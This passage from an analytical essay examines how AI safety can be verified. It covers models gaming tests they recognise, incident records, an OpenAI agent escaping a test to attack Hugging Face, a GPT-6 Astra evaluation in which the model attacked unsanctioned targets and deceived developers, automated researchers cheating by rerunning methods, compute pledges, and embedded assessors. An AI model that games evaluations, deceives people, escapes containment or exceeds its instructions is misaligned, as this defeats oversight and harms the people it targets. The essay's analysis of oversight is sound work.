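They do show how a test can mislead an inspector. Someone who tested the late model while its documents said that graders reward honesty would see it break 9% of its promises, and would have no way to know that the figure could be 87%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same doubt about the scores that companies publish, because training may have taught their models to game the tests. This is the multitask problem again, except that the model, rather than the developer, puts its effort into whatever earns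 the reward.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car regulators have dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked for signs of the official emissions test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned on rollers. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair, but it didn't bring their emissions within the limit. In September 2015, after regulators retested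 the cars and threatened not to approve its new models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The engineers didn't need Volkswagen's help, because anyone can borrow a car and measure its exhaust. The software could change how the engine ran, but it couldn't stop an instrument in the exhaust pipe from measuring the gas. The instrument measured the same gas that the law limited, so the engineers could compare their readings directly with the limit.

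The nearest AI equivalent to measuring emissions is monitoring models in use. A developer can have a second model read a sample of customers' sessions and count how often the first model cheats. The tasks are real, so the model has less reason to treat them as tests. But the records are on the developer's computers and contain customers' secrets, so outsiders can't read them without the developer's help. Outsiders can buy access to the model and give it realistic tasks, but that is another test. No instrument can measure cheating, so someone still has to judge each case.

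Incident records are more public. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well. A rise in reports might only mean that more people use agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection by an evaluator, includes 25 cases in which agents exceeded their instructions and deceived someone. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases. However, an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in such a collection.

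Some incidents leave traces on other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test of hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. Hugging Face had evidence that OpenAI didn't control, which makes this case closer to measuring emissions with an instrument in the exhaust pipe. But this kind of evidence becomes available only after an agent has attacked someone and the victim has noticed.

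### How tests wear out

Developers used to compare their models' programming skills on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. OpenAI, which helped create the test in 2024, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and more than half of the problems in an audited sample had flawed checks, many of which rejected correct solutions. The American standards agency NIST also uses the test as an example of agents obtaining information about a solution that they wouldn't have in real work.

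A safety limit tied to a worn-out test would become easier to meet even if the models were no safer. The parties could switch to a new test, but they would need to know how its scores compare with those from the old test. When the factor for converting methane to its carbon dioxide equivalent changes, countries can recalculate their earlier inventories with the new factor. Testers can similarly run old models on the new test, as long as developers keep those models available.

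Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This should keep the test useful for longer, but a tester who uses a company's model over the internet still sends the questions to that company's computers. Secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle, because a developer that fails can't easily check the questions for mistakes.

### What a failed test is worth

A bad safety test result can be strong evidence even when a good result would be weak evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model hacking tasks in a simulated world, with its safety filters switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It also created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model behaved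 badly even if it recognised that it was being tested.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model passes 60% of the time because it often recognises the test. An inspector who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous should put the chance of danger at 39% after a pass and 89% after a failure. The inspector learns little from a pass, but a failure justifies a closer look or a delay.

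Failing a safety test doesn't prove that a model would act as badly in reality, because a model that recognises a simulation may treat an attack as part of a game.

Passing several tests can be stronger evidence of safety than passing one. If a model passes three independent tests like the one in the example, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 20%. But if the model can recognize all three as tests from the same clue, the second and third add almost nothing. Testers therefore learn more by combining different methods, such as asking secret questions, monitoring the model in use and altering its internal activity. Some of these methods require access that only the developer can give, so it also matters who runs the tests.

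### A model on a given date

A 4% cheating rate on one test isn't equivalent to a 4% rate on another. Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help, but not a model that a company uses only internally. They can usually attribute the result to the developer, though a customer's instructions and tools also affect how an agent behaves.

Safety test scores can't be added up to give a total risk. A company whose agents cheat in 0.8% of 100 million tasks would have 800,000 cases of cheating, eight times as many as a company whose agents cheat in 10% of a million tasks. The cases also differ in severity. The Decoder reports that AISI warns more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often. The permit multipliers in Christoph's carbon-style market would depend on evaluations with the same limits.

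A good score can be easy to fake, since a developer may only need to train a model on similar tests. Even a genuine score applies only to the version the testers examined, with the instructions and tools they gave it, and the developer may release a new version a month later.

A score also doesn't show how much effort the developer made to achieve it. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The reduction may have come from months of research by Anthropic, from a method that someone else had published, or as a side effect of other training.

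## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute: counting what is spent on safety

The amount a developer spends on safety might show how hard it worked to make a model safe, which a test score doesn't. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to safety.

### The promise

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), described a problem with AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, but this stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to solve this within four years. It wanted to build an AI roughly as good as a human at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

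OpenAI made the pledge twice, in slightly different words. Right after introducing the team, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people and folded it into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from a budget that the company revised every quarter. When the researchers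 asked for extra chips between revisions, executives routinely refused. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour its commitment and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was keeping the commitment, and that it had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. It gave no figures for how much compute it had used on safety so far. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated in a post quoted by NDTV that OpenAI was "committed to allocating at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts".

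The 2023 text partly supports this defence, since it mentioned many teams. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to what OpenAI was already doing to make current models like ChatGPT safer, so counting that existing work towards the 20% is a loose reading of the promise. A team of 25 people may have had no sensible use for a fifth of the company's chips, but they asked for more than they had and didn't get it.

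### Twenty percent of what, and when

"Secured to date" most naturally means the chips that OpenAI owned or had on order in July 2023. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many that was. Altman left out "secured to date" in a later post, which makes the pledge sound like a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

One of Kahn's sources said the team also never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

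Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the year it makes the pledge, and its capacity triples every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. Over the four years, it has a total of 4,000 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first year's amount, every year | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, every year | 80 | 2% |
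| 20% of each year's compute | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the pledge requires 40 times as much compute as the least generous. Mission Innovation's members also chose convenient baselines, but their research budgets grew slowly. Compute grows so fast that, on the middle reading, a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year is less than 1% of its capacity in the fourth.

If OpenAI may leave most of the spending until the end, nobody can show that it has broken its pledge before the four years are over in July 2027. That is more than three years after it dissolved the team.

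### What counts as safety work

OpenAI could have specified the base and the timing in one more sentence. Defining safety work is harder, because much of it also makes a model more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, because it is more likely to stop when told to, and also more useful to a customer who asks for a summary.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models were also more truthful and somewhat less toxic. The same training runs improved both the product and its safety, so there is no correct way to divide the electricity they used between the two.

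Suppose a developer called Cedar divides its compute like this:

| Work | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research on controlling much smarter AI | 3% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 2% |
| Running filters and monitors on customers' sessions | 7% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 10% |
| Training models to make up fewer facts | 8% |
| Everything else, mostly more capable models and serving customers | 70% |

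If only the first two lines count, Cedar uses 5% of its compute for safety. Adding the filters and monitors raises the share to 12%, and adding the two kinds of training raises it to 30%. Cedar could therefore fall well short of a 20% pledge or comfortably exceed it with the same allocation of compute, depending on which lines count.

If work with two purposes gets partial credit, the result still depends on the share that counts. Cedar reaches 21% and keeps its promise if half of the training counts, but reaches 18% and breaks it if a third counts. Accountants have a similar problem with oil refineries, which make petrol and diesel from the same barrel. Any rule they agree on for dividing the cost is a convention.

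One could count only the work that Cedar wouldn't have done for profit anyway. This comes closest to what matters for free-riding, because a company doesn't need an agreement to do what its customers already pay for. But outsiders can't observe what Cedar would have done otherwise, and Cedar's managers may not know either.

The better option is probably to publish every line, as countries do in an emissions inventory. Readers could then apply their own definition of safety work and see when a company moved work from one line to another.

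### Staff, papers and grants

Other measures of input avoid the question of which chips to count, but each rewards something of its own.

A company could raise a count of its safety staff by hiring people or by changing job titles. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that responded, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, so under a narrow definition of safety research the number might be zero. OpenAI named eight areas of work, including "Automating Alignment", but did not say how many people worked in any of them.

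Departures may be more informative than headcounts, since no company gains by faking them. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024. But some may have gone to do the same work at a competitor, which would have reduced OpenAI's safety effort without reducing the world's.

Publications are easy to count from outside. The index lists research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, from 2023 to the end of May 2026:

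| Company | Safety publications | Overall grade in the index | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 28 | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 9 | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0 | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0 | F | 0.33 |

A company can raise its count by splitting one result into three papers, and work it must keep secret, such as much of its security work, adds nothing to the count. Still, the gap between 46 and 0 is too wide to explain by different publishing habits. Published research also has the advantage that other developers can use it.

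The companies disclose some of their spending, mostly what they give away. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year to outside safety researchers, and OpenAI has given $7.5 million to a similar fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit connected to the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, as the first part of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes outside testing, industry standards and safety research. The total doesn't show how much is for safety, so this much larger pledge has the same problem as the 2023 pledge.

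### Grades from experts

The index relies on expert judgment in place of a unit of measurement. Seven experts read evidence, sorted into 37 indicators across six areas, on nine companies and grade each company in the areas they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get a company's overall grade.

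Experts can consider things that budgets don't record. The reviewers noticed, for example, that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, which a company can do without changing its safety spending. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding.

But a company can raise its grade by disclosing more as well as by taking more care. One of the six areas is information sharing, so a company that moved from a C to a B there would gain about 0.17 points overall, even if its models stayed just as dangerous. The indicators also include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Such an endorsement is a political position more than a measure of effort.

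A more basic weakness, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true. It also can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The grades are useful for embarrassing the companies at the bottom, but they would be a poor basis for a treaty, because penalties against a country might depend on one professor's judgment that whistleblowing matters more than watermarks.

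### Research by the chip-hour

In 2023 OpenAI planned to use its compute to run an AI that would do safety research. By August 2026 a limited version of this existed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

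Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, picked a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then ran three to five tests and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. An improvement from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if the score on even one test does not improve. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

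The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

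The comparison is generous to the agents. They could see a score and try again, which the humans couldn't. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so its score probably includes some luck. But the difference in price is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost $128 for 6.4 hours, while a researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for a working day. (Neither figure includes the chips for training.)

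For failures like these, some of the effort spent on safety can now be counted. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, and each attempt leaves a record of its code and score. An auditor could check the result by repeating the best-scoring run in an afternoon, whereas no one could have checked the Superalignment team's thinking that way.

The definitions still conflict. Chen and colleagues count hallucination, in which a model makes claims that its source doesn't support, as an alignment failure, but the Future of Life Institute leaves papers on hallucination out of its list of safety research. Chen and colleagues also treat following instructions as a capability to preserve, although OpenAI had called training models to follow instructions a technique for aligning AI.

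### More compute, same safety

Even with a good score, compute spent on safety isn't a reliable guide to safety gained. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. If a method actually closes 30% of the gap and the measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 identical runs will show nearly 36% on average. The developer would record 20 times as much safety compute and a better result, but the model would be no safer.

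A good idea can instead lower reported spending on safety, so that a company with a better method reports less than a company without one. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten failures, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat, nearly 600 times as many. Sonnet's data may have missed problems outside the ten, and savings like this may not hold up.

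The agents also need a test to improve on. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has written tests for failures that are new or very rare, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. They worry that safety research will fall behind as a result, since developers can tell sooner whether a model has become more capable.

Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing, and the agents' success doesn't show that AI can make that choice. In the experiments, tests chosen in advance determined whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that automated researchers can be dangerous in such research because people may miss errors when judging the work. Novelty isn't a reliable guide to quality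 either. When an AI judge allowed only methods it rated as new enough, the winning method did much better in an audit for power seeking but worse in one for sycophancy.

The value of a safety proposal may not become clear for years. If negotiators tried to weight each chip-hour by the quality of the research, the result would depend heavily on whom they asked.

### A floor that auditors could check

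A company could easily write a better pledge than OpenAI's. It could promise that, in every quarter for four years, it will use at least 20% of that quarter's chip-hours for the kinds of work named in an attached list. This would specify what the 20% is a share of, when the compute must be used and what counts as safety work, even if the list is arbitrary.

Auditors could then check the pledge much as they check a company's expenses. Suppose the company used 500 million chip-hours in a quarter and reports 100 million of them as safety work. The auditors pick 200 of the 100 million at random from the computers' logs and look at what the chips were doing. If 30 turn out to be ordinary product development, the true share is about 17%, give or take a percentage point, and the company has broken its promise. Outsiders can't do this check without access to the logs.

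Under such a rule, OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team its chips would have appeared in the accounts within three months, unless the company had spent the compute on other work on the list. Instead, the public learned of the refusal from anonymous sources after the team was disbanded. A floor also means that executives who are short of chips before a product launch can't quietly take them from safety researchers, whose work brings in no revenue that year.

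Companies would first fill the quota with the listed work that also helps sales. Cedar could meet most of a 20% floor by training its models to follow instructions, and would then have little reason to expand the 3% it spends on controlling much smarter AI. A separate minimum for work on control would help. Faking safety work would at least cost a company revenue, since a chip running a pointless safety test can't serve a paying customer.

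A compute pledge also leaves out safety measures that need little compute, and a percentage doesn't limit how much compute goes to other work. If Cedar triples its compute, it can keep its promise while using three times as much to make its models more capable.

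## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anyone auditing a compute pledge needs access to the company's logs. People with that kind of access can also examine things nobody can count, such as whether engineers take a monitor's warnings seriously. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. According to Apollo, tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's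 procedures, for instance whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

### METR at Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its rivals did.

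In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

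On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

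METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. This may be because METR had begun the work two months before that announcement.

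The access still revealed information the public would otherwise have missed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

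METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but its evaluation team may not be.

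### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
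| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

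Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read transcripts from past training runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They have to request any further access, and they will publish their requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce for its work. It approves each Transluce employee beforehand and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models, which outsiders have no other way to test. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them.

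*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a useful provision in Apollo's terms that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

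These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The company also offered to pay every assessor, and some declined.

The pilots still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen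 the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks that the pilots are valuable and the assessors well chosen, but that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

### What governments ask for

The American government has asked companies to hire outside auditors but has not required it. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, and on 3 December they agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company has to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that by the end of the year the companies will publish a roadmap for technical controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that by the end of January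 they will meet minimum standards for internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions January dates for board reviews. The accord has no penalties for missing a deadline.

A binding California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the report on each new model, developers have to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that none were.

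The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and can't find anyone suitable. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Unlike the White House, the AI Office has a legal right to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, even when the company objects. The EU can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

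OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released. It also applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally, but only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

### Reviewing a report without a common method

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report resembles the expert reviews under the Paris Agreement. In both, outsiders read a self-report, ask questions and list weaknesses. For its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

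METR can judge whether a party is doing enough, which Paris reviewers are not allowed to do. But it has no equivalent of the IPCC guidelines, which prescribe how to calculate emissions. Two teams reviewing a country's coal emissions would multiply the same fuel records by the same factor. METR's central estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index, but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Other reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A climate reviewer who found that range would check which method the rules prescribe, whereas METR had to choose a method and explain its choice.

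Companies are also hard to compare without common rules. The closest attempt at a comparison so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. The companies took part voluntarily and approved which non-public facts METR disclosed. In climate reviews, by contrast, the UN secretariat picks the review team, and every country that files a report gets a review.

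### How nuclear inspectors reach a conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades making judgements of this kind. Every year it decides, for each country under its safeguards, whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. It starts with the country's own declarations. Inspectors then count and measure material, seal containers and install cameras. For a plant that handles plutonium, they calculate how much is missing:

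missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 330 kg. Then 20 kg is unaccounted for, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. But if the plant can measure what passes through it only to within 1%, the error is about 80 kg, so the 20 kg gap could be measurement error. Because the gap alone can't show whether any plutonium is actually missing, inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and visits.

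IAEA inspectors also check declarations against other evidence. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that might have shown which was true. In 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Meanwhile, the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme had shown that inspectors could miss such a programme if they visited only declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places at short notice.

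The agency combines declarations, inspections, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. It works out the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon and looks for evidence on each. If the evidence is good enough, it concludes that *all* nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It reached this conclusion for 74 countries for 2023. For most others it concluded only that the *declared* material was in peaceful use, because it couldn't rule out secret activities.

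Apollo plans a similar approach at OpenAI. It would examine whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke the model to do so, whether the model has tried to during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal an attempt. No single answer would establish whether a model is dangerous, but together the answers would make a dangerous one harder to miss.

Nuclear inspectors have advantages that AI assessors lack. Every route to a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to make, so inspectors know what to look for. Training a large model needs chips, but copying a finished one needs only storage. Treaties oblige countries to admit inspectors, and a refusal counts against them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could end their arrangements. The IAEA's member states fund it jointly, so no country hires its own inspectors. (A country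 can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023.)

The IAEA also has a narrower question to answer, which is whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It doesn't judge whether a country's nuclear policy is wise or how hard its officials work at safety. AI assessors have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a technology that nobody fully understands. They would do better to copy the IAEA's method on questions of fact, such as whether monitors covered every internal use of a model, and to treat their views on overall risk as expert opinion.

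### Capture, redaction and absent rivals

Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

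METR's record is the best reply to the charge that it is too friendly. It found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company had already passed a warning threshold. It also bars donations from employees of leading AI companies. But the last objection remains, because an assessor that needs to be invited back may soften its wording without noticing, and METR needs both the access and the free computing.

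Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners, and METR, unlike a bank regulator, can't order the company to fix problems. Even bank examiners haven't always succeeded. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, because its supervisors had identified many of its problems but hadn't made it fix them in time.

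Redaction raises a different problem, because companies have good reasons to redact but could use the same reasons to hide embarrassing facts. Anthropic said its November redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster, and publishing that information could increase the danger. One remedy is to give the full text to a body that the company doesn't control. Transluce's full text goes to a board committee, which helps, though a regulator would be more independent.

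The White House deadlines encourage companies to treat hiring an auditor as a formality. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, but OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist. Officials could announce in January that all six companies have an auditor, but that would only measure how many had signed contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Still, a deadline gets assessors inside the companies, and what they learn there may lead to standards.

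The hardest objection to answer is that embedded assessors would do little to reassure foreign rivals. The accord covers only American companies, and all the developers that METR lists as past partners are American or American-owned. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company, especially if the company has removed most of the evidence. Embedded assessors could reduce suspicion among American developers, which would help with commitments like Anthropic's that depend on what others do. For an agreement between states, the assessors would need to come from both sides or from an international body, as IAEA inspectors do.

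### Confirming a pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The parties to an agreement would want to reward costly precautions like this one, if outsiders could confirm them.

Outsiders could confirm very little. Customers could still use ChatGPT, and the heat from a data centre wouldn't have shown what its chips were doing. METR had staff inside another leading developer, Anthropic, during those eleven days, but OpenAI didn't announce its own four pilots until six weeks after the pause ended.

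Assessors inside the company could have checked it by sampling chip-hours from the logs, as auditors of a compute pledge would. Sixty samples would very probably have exposed a secret training run on 5% of the chips. Sampling jobs would work much less well, because one huge run counts as a single job among thousands. The assessors would also have to compare the logs with power meters or a list of all the chips, in case the logs left out the secret run. METR's planned assessment might provide some evidence later, since it includes saved copies of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If that run was under way in September, there should be an eleven-day gap in the copies' dates.

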